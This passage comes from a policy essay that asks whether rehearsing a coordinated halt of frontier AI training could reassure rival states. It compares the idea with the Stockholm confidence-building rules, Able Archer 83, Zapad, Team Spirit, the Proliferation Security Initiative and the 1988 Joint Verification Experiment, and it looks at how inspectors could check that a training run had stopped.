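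The British defence secretary, George Younger, told Parliament in December 1987 that on-site inspection was a significant way of achieving greater trust on all sides (Hansard, 1987). Compliance also improved. SIPRI contrasts the good conduct of 1987 with the decade after Helsinki, when East and West argued over whether the other was keeping the rules. The Warsaw Pact invited Western observers to nine exercises in 1987, more than in the previous ten years together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (2012), von Arx credited Europe's arms control arrangements as a whole with creating a culture of openness between states.

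The timing suggests another explanation, that relations improved first and the rules were one of the results. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and met President Reagan in Geneva that November. According to the U.S. Department of State history, this summit gave the Stockholm talks political impetus, but success looked possible only in the late summer of 1986, when the Soviet Union showed it would accept on-site inspection. A history published by the National Defense University links the progress on military matters to growing agreement on human rights.

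Jane Sharp, who wrote the SIPRI chapter, took a position between the two. She thought the Stockholm measures "reflect and reinforce" cooperation that already existed, and called them "fair weather" measures, tolerable to armed forces that were not planning aggression. She believed advances in satellite observation had done more than the rules to make secret preparations for an attack virtually impossible.

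The 1987 record can't show whether compulsory rules built confidence, because relations warmed at almost the same time as they took effect. Weak rules were in force throughout the Helsinki decade and led to quarrels, so a promise of notice is evidently not enough by itself. No one knows whether strong rules would have done better in 1980, because Moscow would not have accepted them.

States also used the Vienna rules in a later period of bad relations. During the first year of the conflict in Ukraine, 27 states carried out 19 checks there and 11 states carried out five in Russia, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*. But the checks were blocked in the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control, where outsiders most needed them, and the rules did not prevent Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In September 2025, two American soldiers observed a joint Russian-Belarusian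 exercise near Barysaw, north-east of Minsk, and the defence minister of Belarus ordered that they get the best seats. Washington had recently re-established contact with the country's leader, Alexander Lukashenko, according to *US soldiers as observers at Russian-Belarusian military drills* (2025), so the soldiers' presence looks more like a result of better relations than a cause.

The rules seem mainly to have reflected the thaw, then strengthened it by giving each side many easy chances to check the other for cheating and find none. A notified halt drill could plausibly do the same for American and Chinese officials who had already decided to work together. If relations were as bad as those between the blocs in 1980, the Helsinki record gives little reason to expect a drill to help much.

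### What would replace a troop count

The Stockholm rules are credible mostly because they set fixed thresholds, follow a routine calendar, apply reciprocally and give states a right to observe one another's exercises. Some of these features would be much easier to reproduce in a halt drill than others.

Troops and tanks made good thresholds because people could count them and because more of them meant more danger. The exact figure was less important. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Western negotiators accepted a higher threshold than they thought best rather than lose the agreement over a couple of thousand men.

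The obvious replacement is the number of AI chips a drill stops. Outsiders could partly check this number from electricity use. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so idling 100,000 of them would cut demand by as much as 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

But the number of idle chips measures what the organisers give up, and a rival would worry more about what the organisers could do to it. A tabletop exercise about cutting off another country's chip supply stops no chips, so it would fall below any threshold based on that number. The Stockholm negotiators had a similar problem with parachute assaults and amphibious landings, which are dangerous even with few troops. They required notice of these operations if they involved at least 3,000 troops, less than a quarter of the general threshold. Rules for halt drills could likewise set a threshold for chips stopped and also require notice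 of any rehearsal, however small, of action against computing outside the participants' own territory.

### The calendar and reciprocity

A calendar of military exercises is easy to copy, but much of its value came from the number of exercises in it. European states gave notice of nearly sixty in 1987, so each government knew what a normal year looked like and could spot a departure from it. Governments would have no earlier drills to compare with the first AI halt drill, so it would probably be the most alarming one, however carefully the organisers announced it.

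Six weeks' notice of a halt drill would also give a dishonest company time to move an important training run to another site. Armies did not have this problem, because the same notice did not help a state hide 15,000 men in a field. The Stockholm calendar gave a fourteen-day period in which each exercise was due to start. A drill calendar could do the same and let the rival choose the day.

The Stockholm Document's exemption for surprise exercises would be dangerous to copy for AI halt drills. If commanders called an exercise without warning their own troops, their government had to give notice only when it began and invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Surprise drills would be the best way to practice an emergency halt, but under this rule a state could hold a one-day surprise drill without inviting observers.

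Reciprocity is harder to arrange. By late April 1988, the Soviet Union and East Germany had inspected four NATO exercises, while the United States and Britain had inspected five Warsaw Pact ones, according to figures given to the British Parliament (Hansard 1988). Every government that sent inspectors knew it might have to receive some, so it had a reason to behave well as both guest and host. The two sides did not have to be equally open. NATO's staff officers said they were fully satisfied, even though NATO briefed visitors inside its command posts and the Soviets kept theirs closed. If the organisers of a halt drill were the only ones stopping chips and opening datacentres, their rival could learn a good deal without committing itself to anything. The organisers might offer that once as a gesture, but voters and companies would probably object to doing so routinely.

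### What an observer in a datacentre could confirm

Most of what the inspectors near Minsk needed to see was outdoors, but observers of an AI halt would have to go inside datacentres, among equipment that the owner regards as a trade secret. An observer walking the rows of machines could count racks and read the power meters. With access to the software that assigns work to the chips, the observer could also check that the training run had left the list of active jobs at the agreed hour.

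Inspectors could also check that a training run resumes from the point where it stopped. When the run stops, they could record a digital fingerprint of the saved model (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) and compare it with the fingerprint of the file used to restart the run. The company would not have to show them the model itself. A match would not rule out training elsewhere during the halt, because someone could have sent a copy of the model over a network.

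*The Foreign Service Journal* (2009) suggests that anyone planning inspections should ask whether the forbidden items are large and hard to hide or small and mobile. Because datacentres are large and models are small, inspectors would be much better at confirming that a datacentre had stopped operating than that a project had stopped. The journal adds that an inspection is only a snapshot. A snapshot of an army division stays accurate for a while because the division takes days to gather, but a company can restart a training run soon after the inspectors leave.

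The Stockholm timetable would also be too slow. It allowed a host to keep inspectors out for 36 hours, longer than a 24-hour drill would last. Inspectors would have to arrive before the drill began or already be stationed at the main sites.

Successfully observing a drill would not test whether states could verify a real halt. When President Reagan announced the Stockholm agreement in September 1986, he said that its inspection provisions were "very different" from those his government would require to verify limits on forces (Reagan Library (1986)). Checking an exercise meant comparing one announced activity with its description, whereas checking a limit, such as a real halt, means establishing that nothing forbidden is happening anywhere. The United States and the Soviet Union practised something closer to this in 1988, when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification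 Experiment.

### Good news and bad news

The main weakness of the analogy is that the better a halt drill goes, the more a rival that fears being halted itself has to worry about. A military exercise that goes to plan has the opposite effect. Near Minsk, the American officers established that the Soviet force was as small as announced, which made an attack seem less likely. The more closely the Soviets kept to the plan, the safer NATO could feel.

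Military exercises also display power, so they differ from a halt drill only in degree. In September 1987, about 80,000 NATO troops took part in Certain Strike, the field phase of an exercise meant to show that America could reinforce West Germany in a crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *The World : 80,000 in NATO Games* reported that Warsaw Pact officers watched it, and the number of agreements between East and West did not fall afterwards. But NATO held that exercise every year, and its opponents already knew roughly what it could do. No government has yet shown that it can halt frontier AI training, so a rival would learn far more from the first successful drill.

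Whether a halt drill reassures rival states would depend partly on what the organisers practise. In the Stockholm agreement, states promised not to make a show of force to induce another state to give up its sovereign rights. Rules for halt drills could include a similar promise, backed by a ban on rehearsing measures against anyone outside the halt agreement. Observers could check whether the organisers followed that ban during the drill, but not whether they would follow it afterwards.

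## Military exercises that alarmed, and what the statistics show

The Soviet exercise near Minsk in 1987 was as small as Moscow had announced. Other exercises have frightened the governments watching them, confused the people running them or hidden preparations for an invasion. Governments also use exercises to intimidate. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) quotes NATO's current guidance, which describes exercises as valuable for showing potential adversaries the alliance's "capability, readiness and resolve". It adds that states may exercise more than their preparedness requires, because an opponent can learn something from the extra effort. A rival could therefore take a halt drill as a threat without being paranoid, since governments often want their exercises to be taken that way.

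### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which headquarters exchanged messages and troops moved only on paper. According to *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021), the exercise's imaginary war began in Yemen. Fighting there, in Syria and in Iran gradually drew in the superpowers, and Soviet forces then took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway.

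The Soviet reaction was partly real. Moscow flew more intelligence missions and put air units in East Germany and Poland on higher readiness. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that the Soviet Union also raised alert levels across its forces and suspended air traffic, and that the alert ended with the exercise.

American officials disagreed about what this meant. A CIA estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. But President Reagan wondered whether they might be "scared of us & think we are a threat", according to documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. In February 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the work of the intelligence agencies, concluded that Washington might inadvertently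 have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board gave weight to reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. The National Security Archive, which spent twelve years getting the board's report released, considers the report the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

Several historians doubt that Able Archer 83 caused a serious war scare. Mark Kramer called the episode a "non-crisis" in 2013. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that Project RYaN, the Soviet intelligence effort that supposedly set off the fear of a surprise attack, was then far from operational. It also describes Warsaw Pact observers following the exercise quite calmly. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) used a US Air Force report to show that a journal article had given the wrong dates for the exercise.

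The two camps disagree more about what Soviet leaders believed than about what Soviet forces did. An army can raise its readiness because it expects an attack, or as a precaution while an opponent practises nuclear war nearby. The evidence that the Soviets were taking precautions is stronger than the evidence that they expected an attack.

Even on the calmer reading, the episode suggests that the organisers of a halt drill could struggle to find out whether they had alarmed anyone. In 1983, the United States had satellites, spies and a large intelligence service devoted to the Soviet Union, and its experts still disagreed more than six years later. A rival that quietly ordered more chips after a drill, or moved a training project somewhere less visible, would be harder to interpret than one that put aircraft on alert.

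Able Archer also shows that an exercise can cause concern without large troop movements. Its threatening subject mattered more than its size, and the same would be true of a tabletop exercise about cutting off a rival's chips.

### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

An exercise can also mislead the side that runs it. On 9 November 1979, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, reported that Soviet missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes how the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned that it was false.

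A technician mistakenly loaded a NORAD computer with a training tape that simulated a large Soviet attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The National Security Archive attributes the error to routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, practice data got into a system used for real warnings.

Accounts also differ on how far the response went. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert, bomber crews boarding their planes and the president's airborne command post taking off without him. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* relies on an American diplomatic account from the time, in which air-defence fighters took off without nuclear weapons and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert. American diplomats had some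 reason to play the scare down, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Both sources agree that checks exposed the error within about six minutes. Satellite data did not confirm any missiles.

Twelve days later, Brzezinski's aide William Odom forwarded the defence secretary's explanation with a memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Odom thought the explanation added very little, but that Carter should have a chance to read it, "if only for the record". Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, however, said that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. NORAD afterwards changed its procedures so that training tapes could not run on the main system.

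A halt drill could go wrong in a similar way. A ministry might send companies a practice order to stop every training run above the threshold, and someone might forward it without the word "exercise". A company that obeyed would lose some hours of work, then restart from its saved copies. The mistake would be embarrassing, but far less dangerous than a false report of missiles.

Two other mistakes would be worse. The practice message might reach the rival over the hotline without its label and look like a demand to halt or news of an AI emergency. Or, after several drills, the people responsible might assume that a real order was practice, which would defeat the purpose of drilling. Complacency of the kind Shulman complained about would make this second mistake more likely.

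Eurasia Review describes how software could make the confusion harder to notice. One AI assistant summarises an invented event, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. An officer who receives all three sees reports that seem to confirm one another, although they all come from the same invented event. The article recommends permissions that expire when the exercise ends, and labels that stay attached to a report as it passes between systems. It also suggests deliberately removing a label to see who notices. Organisers of a halt drill could easily adopt all of these measures. They could also require companies to confirm any order over a second channel, which would provide an independent check, as the satellites did in 1979.

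### Zapad-2017 and the exercise that became an invasion

Russia's large exercises on its western border raised a different problem, because outsiders doubted the announcements. For Zapad-2017, Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document requires them to invite observers. Western estimates ran as high as 100,000. Part of the gap arose because Russia held other exercises at about the same time and treated them as separate. An organiser can stay under such a limit by dividing one activity into several smaller ones.

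Russia had also used the exemption for exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea. The exemption exists so that armies can test their true readiness, but this exercise also put a large force on alert near Ukraine just as Russia was moving to take Crimea.

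*Military Exercises as Geopolitical Messaging in the NATO-Russia Dynamic* (2018) argues that Russia and NATO both increased the risk of instability by enlarging their exercises and moving them into more sensitive places, possibly without improving deterrence.

The clearest abuse of a military exercise came in February 2022. Russia sent about 30,000 troops, by NATO's estimate, to Belarus for a joint exercise due to end on 20 February. At the start of the month, Blankenship (2022) noted in *Will NATO Military Exercises Deter Russian Expansion?* that more than 100,000 Russian troops had already gathered around Ukraine. On the day the exercise was due to end, Belarus announced that it would continue. Four days later, Russian troops crossed from Belarus into Ukraine and headed for Kyiv.

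The exercise gave Russia a public reason to keep an army within reach of Kyiv, though it did not fool everyone, since Washington had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks. It also made every later announcement of the same kind less believable.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much less reassuring an announcement can become. Suppose that nine in ten large gatherings of troops are ordinary exercises and one in ten is preparation for an attack. Honest states announce their exercises 95% of the time. If attackers announce a false exercise only 10% of the time, an announced gathering has about a 1 in 87 chance of being preparation for an attack. Now suppose that a notorious case persuades everyone that half of attackers would announce an exercise as cover. Neighbours would then put the chance at about 1 in 18, nearly five times higher, even though honest states had not changed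 their conduct.

The first abuse of a halt drill might be a company secretly continuing a training run while its competitors paused. Organisers of later drills would then have to offer inspections, because an announcement would no longer be enough to earn trust. A rival would be more alarmed by a drill that did not end. If the organisers rehearsed withholding chip shipments for 48 hours and then extended the exercise, the rival would be facing an embargo. After 2022, any government would notice if an exercise ran past its published end.

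### Team Spirit

Korea offers a longer record of one state objecting to others' exercises. The United States and South Korea have trained together regularly since 1976, and their main Cold War exercise was Team Spirit. *War Games* (D'Orazio 2012) describes it as the largest multinational exercise ever held, at its peak almost four times the size of NATO's biggest. North Korea called such exercises a dress rehearsal for war and often put its army on alert during them.

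In January 1992, the United States and South Korea cancelled that year's Team Spirit exercise. The same month, North Korea signed an agreement to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites. The exercise resumed in March 1993. North Korea put itself on a war footing, and on 12 March, during the exercise, it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American official who visited Pyongyang that year recalled that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, shook with anger when he discussed Team Spirit.

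The sequence, with the exercise off, on and then off again, was not a clean test of the exercise's effect. In February 1993, the nuclear agency demanded to inspect two sites that North Korea wanted to keep closed, and North Korea gave both the demand and the exercise as reasons for leaving the treaty. It might have left even without Team Spirit. Its leaders' anger was probably real, but it also helped them in negotiations.

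The allies suspended Team Spirit again in 1994, 1995 and 1996, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *One Piece of a Larger Puzzle*, while they negotiated and began to carry out a deal on North Korea's nuclear programme. Although North Korea had obtained an end to the largest display, the allies kept preparing for war. In 1995, they introduced a new exercise to replace the training lost with Team Spirit, and two older exercises became more important.

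A series of halt drills could similarly become a bargaining chip. The organisers might offer to skip one in return for chip records or visits to datacentres. Resuming the drills after such a pause would then signal that talks were going badly, as the return of a routine exercise did in 1993.

### Did North Korea really react?

Anecdotes about angry leaders can't show whether North Korea behaved worse during exercises than at other times. D'Orazio tried to measure the difference for 1998 to 2010. A computer program scanned 6.5 million news documents from 75 sources and recorded who did what to whom, and when. D'Orazio used these records to count North Korea's hostile words (such as threats and demands) and hostile acts (from shows of force to fighting) towards the United States and South Korea each week.

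He then compared weeks with an exercise, and the two weeks before and after, with the rest of the period. He used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that come in bursts, and got twelve estimates, one for each combination of target, type of hostility and time. Only two were statistically significant at the 10% level, meaning that a result as strong would occur less than one time in ten if exercises had no effect. With twelve tests, about one would be expected to reach that level by chance.

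The table shows some of his coefficients as percentage changes from weeks not close to any exercise. Asterisks mark statistically significant results. High-intensity exercises were those that moved real forces, plus a few held in response to North Korean actions.

| North Korean behaviour | All exercises | High-intensity | Low-intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile acts towards the United States, during the exercise | +59%* | +116%* | +1% |
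| Hostile acts towards South Korea, in the two weeks before | +71%* | +108%* | +25% |
| Hostile words towards the United States, during the exercise | +22% | +25% | +20% |
| Hostile words towards South Korea, during the exercise | −1% | −4% | +3% |

D'Orazio concluded that North Korea does not systematically escalate in response to exercises. He thinks it does react to them, but that it reacts angrily to so many things that its reaction to an exercise hardly stands out. He also attributes the lack of escalation partly to advance notice, which lets North Korea know that the exercise is only an exercise and gives it time to prepare a routine protest.

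That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. The estimates are imprecise, and the 59% increase is compatible with a true increase of anywhere from about 6% to 139%. Hostile acts roughly doubled around high-intensity exercises on two of the measures. But when D'Orazio compared high- and low-intensity exercises directly, only hostile acts towards South Korea differed significantly. Exercises that move real forces may provoke some physical response, while computer-simulated ones seem to provoke little.

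This is weak evidence that tabletop halt drills would alarm rivals less than live ones. Able Archer, a command-post exercise on a frightening subject, is evidence to the contrary. The increase before exercises also matters because Washington and Seoul announce them in advance. A rival might likewise react to the announcement of a halt drill before any chips had stopped.

Bernhardt and Sukin (2021) disagree with D'Orazio. In *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, they argue that exercises provoke threats and hostile acts from North Korea rather than deterring it, because its leaders see the exercises as a serious danger. If so, the allies could give up some exercises in return for calmer behaviour. D'Orazio thought cancelling exercises might be a suitable gesture of goodwill but would not fundamentally change what North Korea says or does.

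The disagreement may come partly from the years studied. Beyond Parallel, a Korea project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, covered 2005 to 2016 in *DPRK Provocations During KR & FE Exercises* and reported a "null effect". Relations between Washington and Pyongyang stayed as good or as bad as they had been before an exercise. Beyond Parallel (2016) found the same for the autumn exercises. But it reported that small provocations around the exercises became more common after 2009, and more intense once Kim Jong Un took power. D'Orazio's data end in 2010, so they mostly miss that change.

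North Korea's timing varies as well. It fired ballistic missiles three times during the spring exercise of 2023 and twice during the later one that year, but South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff described a launch during the March 2026 exercise as rare since 2020, according to Yang's *North Korea Launches Ballistic Missiles... Unusual Move During South Korea-US Drills*. NK News' *Patterns of behavior* finds that North Korea usually waits until an exercise is over, unless major American forces take part. In August 2026, it launched missiles on the 6th and the 12th, before an exercise that began on the 17th. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* interpreted the launches as a protest against security cooperation among the United States, South Korea and Japan, of which the exercise was only one part. A count of launches during that exercise would leave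 out both.

### Exercises between allies

Korea is one unusual case. *Deterrence and Restraint* (Kuo and Blankenship, 2022) studied joint exercises worldwide from 1973 to 2003. States began a multinational exercise every 8.9 days on average, or about 41 a year. The data recorded Russia's conduct towards Georgia separately from Georgia's towards Russia, and did the same for every other pair of countries. The statistical model first accounted for what leads states to start a conflict, then estimated whether exercises made a conflict escalate. Without the first stage, exercises might look dangerous merely because states hold them where conflict is already likely.

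They found that joint exercises in general did not escalate conflict, and that exercises between formal allies made escalation less likely. They argue that an alliance restrains its members by limiting what each will support, while the exercise shows an opponent that they can fight together. Partners without an alliance have no such limits. In 2008, Georgia took part in an exercise with fifteen other countries, five of them in NATO. That exercise and other signals persuaded Georgia's president that the West would support a tougher line on two breakaway regions, and within about a month Georgia was at war with Russia.

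Blankenship adds that an exercise is an unclear signal by itself, because countries with little prospect of fighting side by side often train together. An alliance makes the exercise's purpose clear to the opponent. On 1 February 2022, he applied this argument to Ukraine, warning that NATO's exercises there were unlikely to deter Russia on their own. Russia invaded three weeks later, which fits his argument, though one case can't confirm it. *The Restraint Effect of Alliances on Military Responses during Crises* draws on the same line of work and suggests that allies restrain one another most during a crisis.

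This finding doesn't show that a halt drill among American allies would be safe. The alliances studied deter an attack, and an opponent can avoid the consequences by not attacking. A rival watching a halt drill may fear losing its AI programme, and it can't remove that danger by leaving its neighbours alone. The value of written limits may still carry over. If the organisers had already signed an agreement that set out whom a halt would bind and what they would never do to outsiders, a rival would have less to guess about. A drill without such an agreement would be closer to Georgia's exercise, in which participants could draw different conclusions about what their partners had promised.

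One more study is a warning against leaning too hard on either theory of escalation. *What is Escalation?* (2024) ranked 140 kinds of behaviour by whether they tend to appear early or late in international crises. It found that the old debate between deterrence and the spiral model had little power to predict what happened next, and little sign that states backed down because an opponent had escalated. (The research is observational, and the paper is cautious about causes.)

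### Carrying the numbers over to AI

These studies do give a reason to discount loud objections. North Korea has condemned exercises for decades, usually without doing anything drastic. If Beijing denounced a halt drill, the denunciation alone would be weak evidence of what it planned to do.

The studies are much weaker evidence about quiet reactions, which matter more for AI. A missile launch makes the news, so software that scans newspapers can count it, but a decision to stockpile chips or start a large training run early might go unreported. A researcher using D'Orazio's method after a halt drill might find no increase in hostility even though the rival was doing what the drill's critics had feared. North Korea also had few ways to improve its position during a two-week exercise, whereas a state close to the AI frontier could respond by training faster.

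Nearly all the exercises in the data were routine. A first halt drill would most resemble an exercise outside the usual calendar, and D'Orazio had only four of those, too few to study separately. Governments also choose when to exercise. Washington and Seoul suspended Team Spirit while they were bargaining with North Korea, so some of the calm in those years may have come from the talks. Organisers would probably choose a quiet moment for a halt drill too, so an uneventful first drill would be poor evidence of how a rival would react during a crisis.

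Direct evidence on China is thin. The Modern War Institute's *How to Train Your Dragon* extends a dataset on American and Chinese exercises to 2024, but it uses the data to track China's growing network of military partners. It urges the United States to watch those exercises closely in case they give China an unchallenged strategic advantage. Analysts in Beijing could easily raise the same concern about an American-led halt drill.

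Chinese officers have accepted invitations to observe Cobra Gold, an exercise led by the United States and Thailand. Crisis Group's *Military Exercises and Stability on the Korean Peninsula* cites their attendance, and that of Russian officers, as part of its case for North Korea observing its neighbours' exercises. Cobra Gold is a weak precedent for rehearsing an AI halt, since nobody there was practising how to stop a Chinese programme.

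## Exercises in stopping or checking others, with the rival inside or outside

A halt drill would rehearse stopping an activity and checking that it had stopped, which ordinary military exercises rarely do. Governments have practised both in other fields. Since 2003, a growing group of governments that does not include China or North Korea has trained to intercept weapons cargo. In 1988, American and Soviet experts measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. RIMPAC, an American-led naval exercise off Hawaii, is less like a halt drill, but China has been both a guest and an outsider, so its behaviour in the two positions can be compared.

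### Practising to seize cargo

In December 2002, a Spanish warship acting on American intelligence stopped the So San, a North Korean freighter, and found fifteen Scud missiles under bags of cement. Yemen had bought them legally, so the Spanish had no grounds to keep them and let the ship go. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), in which governments cooperate to intercept shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and the materials for making them.

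The PSI has no treaty and no secretariat. A government joins by endorsing a statement of principles, and the number of endorsers has grown from eleven to 116. Dunne points out in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2013) that the statement creates no new legal powers. Participants promise to use the powers they already have, for example by searching suspicious ships under their own flags. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), the United States has also signed boarding agreements with eleven countries, many of which register ships for foreign owners. These countries typically have two hours to refuse an American request to board.

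The exercises began within months. After one in the Mediterranean, the captain of an American frigate said the participants were ready for joint interceptions "at a moment's notice", according to *Maritime Interdiction Exercise Successful in Med* (2003). Many later exercises were less conspicuous. The initiative's own list, *Proliferation Security Initiative Activities 2003-2018* (2018), includes five exercises between July and December 2016, four of which were tabletop exercises or workshops that included one.

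The larger exercises in Asia and the Pacific combine several kinds of practice. At Pacific Shield, which Japan hosted in December 2025, experts from 26 countries talked through a scenario in Tokyo. Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces trained at sea, and Japanese customs officers, police and coast guards practised in port. At the 2026 exercise in Auckland, according to a Korean-language report by VOA (2026), New Zealand's navy intercepted a ship acting as a smuggling vessel, and officials then rehearsed what to do once it docked.

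The Australian Department of Defence's *APER Joint Statement Exercise Pacific Shield 2025* (2025) describes the exercises as "a clear signal to proliferators that their activities are being monitored". But the exercises give a partly misleading picture of what participants do. Dunne found that most real interceptions happen in port, where customs officers act under national law, and that boardings on the high seas are among the least likely. A government that watched only the warships would expect the wrong kind of interference. A halt drill could mislead in the same way if its most dramatic part, such as blocking a shipment of chips, was something the organisers expected to do only rarely.

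### Why China stayed out

In September 2005, Zhang Yan, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, objected to the PSI because of doubts about the legality of interceptions, according to UPI's *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (2005). The ministry also supports the view of many developing countries that the world should deal with proliferation through universal, non-discriminatory agreements that every country has helped negotiate. The United States and ten partners started the PSI, and other countries could only endorse principles that were already written.

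Beijing had a further reason to be wary. Under the statement of principles of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), participants agree not to carry weapons cargo to or from "states or non-state actors of proliferation concern". The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Realpolitik and the Proliferation Security Initiative* reports that John Bolton, the American under secretary for arms control, told a United Nations conference in April 2004 that China "has remained a country of proliferation concern". Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington was inviting them to join a group that might one day stop their own ships.

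The legal objection has also weakened over time. Writing from a Chinese perspective, Su (2012) concluded in *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea* that the actions taken under the PSI had largely been lawful. China had still not joined in 2018, so legality was probably never its only reason for staying out.

Staying out affected China's actions, mainly at the United Nations. In 2004, the United States wanted Security Council Resolution 1540 to call on states to interdict weapons shipments. China objected, and the drafters replaced that wording with a call for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking". Yet in June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, China voted for Resolution 1874, which set out procedures for intercepting North Korean weapons cargo. It could have vetoed either text. China seems to have objected less to interception than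 to a group of states claiming the right to decide whom to intercept.

China also sent officials to a PSI outreach meeting in May 2008. In a leaked American cable, published by Scoop as *China's Reaction*, a Chinese diplomat said that China's position had not changed but that staying outside "has not prevented our cooperation". If China responded to a halt drill in the same way, it might refuse to endorse the drill and try to weaken any United Nations text that supported it, but still answer messages on the incident hotline. The organisers would be wrong to treat the refusal as the end of cooperation.

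### North Korea's reaction in 2009

North Korea had far more to fear from the PSI and reacted more angrily. It had warned that it would treat South Korean participation as an act of war. Arms Control Today's *N. Korean Nuclear Test Prompts Global Rebuke* reports that Seoul considered joining after the North's rocket launch in April 2009 but hesitated, partly because officials worried about how the North would respond. South Korea joined in late May, a day after the North's nuclear test. A South Korean diplomat said the main purpose was to deter the North from moving weapons technology through the South's territory.

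On 27 May, North Korea's military declared that it was no longer bound by the 1953 armistice and could not guarantee the safety of American and South Korean ships off its west coast, DW (2009) reported. The North condemned the South's membership but threatened to use force only if the South stopped and searched North Korean ships. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N Korea says South nearing an act of war* (2009) quotes its promise of "immediate, strong military measures" in that case.

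Later events are harder to interpret. In March 2010, the South Korean warship Cheonan sank near the disputed sea border, killing 46 sailors. Investigators led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo, which Pyongyang denied. The two navies had fought in those waters in 1999 and 2002, before the PSI existed, so the sinking is poor evidence that South Korea's joining the PSI made the North more violent. The North's renunciation of the armistice also looks mostly rhetorical, since it renounced the armistice again in 2013. South Korea hosted PSI exercises in 2019 and 2023.

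Seoul joined the PSI the day after North Korea's nuclear test, so the move looked like a punishment, and North Korea was already in a confrontation with most of the world. Nobody can separate its anger about the PSI from its anger about everything else that week. If a halt drill were announced just after new chip controls, the organisers would be equally unsure which one the rival was reacting to.

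### Did the PSI stop anything?

Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice credited the PSI with eleven interceptions in nine months, and by July 2006 another American official put the total above thirty. The best-known claimed success is the October 2003 search in Italy of the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts for Libya's nuclear programme. But Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* reports that foreign officials familiar with the case, and the American assistant secretary of state responsible at the time, said the operation grew out of earlier work.

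The Congressional Research Service notes that interceptions may rise because intelligence has improved or because there is more smuggling, so better counting would not settle the matter. The PSI also covers only commercial transport. In 2002, a Pakistani military aircraft collected missile cargo in North Korea, and no PSI exercise could have prepared anyone to stop it, because states cannot lawfully seize government aircraft. A country that saw a threat to its ships could switch to government planes, and the exercises would show it which routes to avoid.

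The loud reactions to the PSI were mostly verbal, and the evidence is too poor to show whether smuggling changed. The clearest change in behaviour came from China, which had made no threats but worked on the wording of a United Nations resolution.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1987, the United States had still not ratified it, because it disagreed with the Soviet Union about how to measure the power of an explosion.

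Moscow preferred seismometers, which estimate a bomb's power from the tremors it sends through the ground. The estimate depends on the rock, so the same tremor can indicate bombs of different power in Nevada and Kazakhstan. American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two. A reading of 150 kilotons could then come from a legal test of 75 kilotons or an illegal one of 300. Other experts thought that calibrating the Soviet site could cut the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3, narrowing the range to 115 to 195 kilotons.

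Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX, which required people and equipment at the test site. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that it works because a more powerful explosion sends out a faster shock wave at first. In September 1987, the foreign ministers agreed in principle to hold an experiment but could not agree on the method. That December they decided to allow both methods, which would become part of the treaty's verification system if the measurements proved accurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

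The Joint Verification Experiment took place in 1988, first in Nevada on 17 August and then near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The on-site measurement worked roughly as follows:

1. Workers drilled a deep shaft for the bomb and a narrower hole about ten metres away.
2. Technicians lowered a long electrical cable into the second hole and connected it to recorders on the surface.
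3. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable, first at the point nearest the bomb and then further and further up.
4. The recorders sent electrical pulses down the cable and timed their echoes from the crushed end. They did this again and again within a few thousandths of a second, which showed how quickly the cable was getting shorter.
5. From the speed of the crushing, the experts worked out the speed of the shock wave, and from that the power of the bomb. They could then compare the result with the seismic readings.

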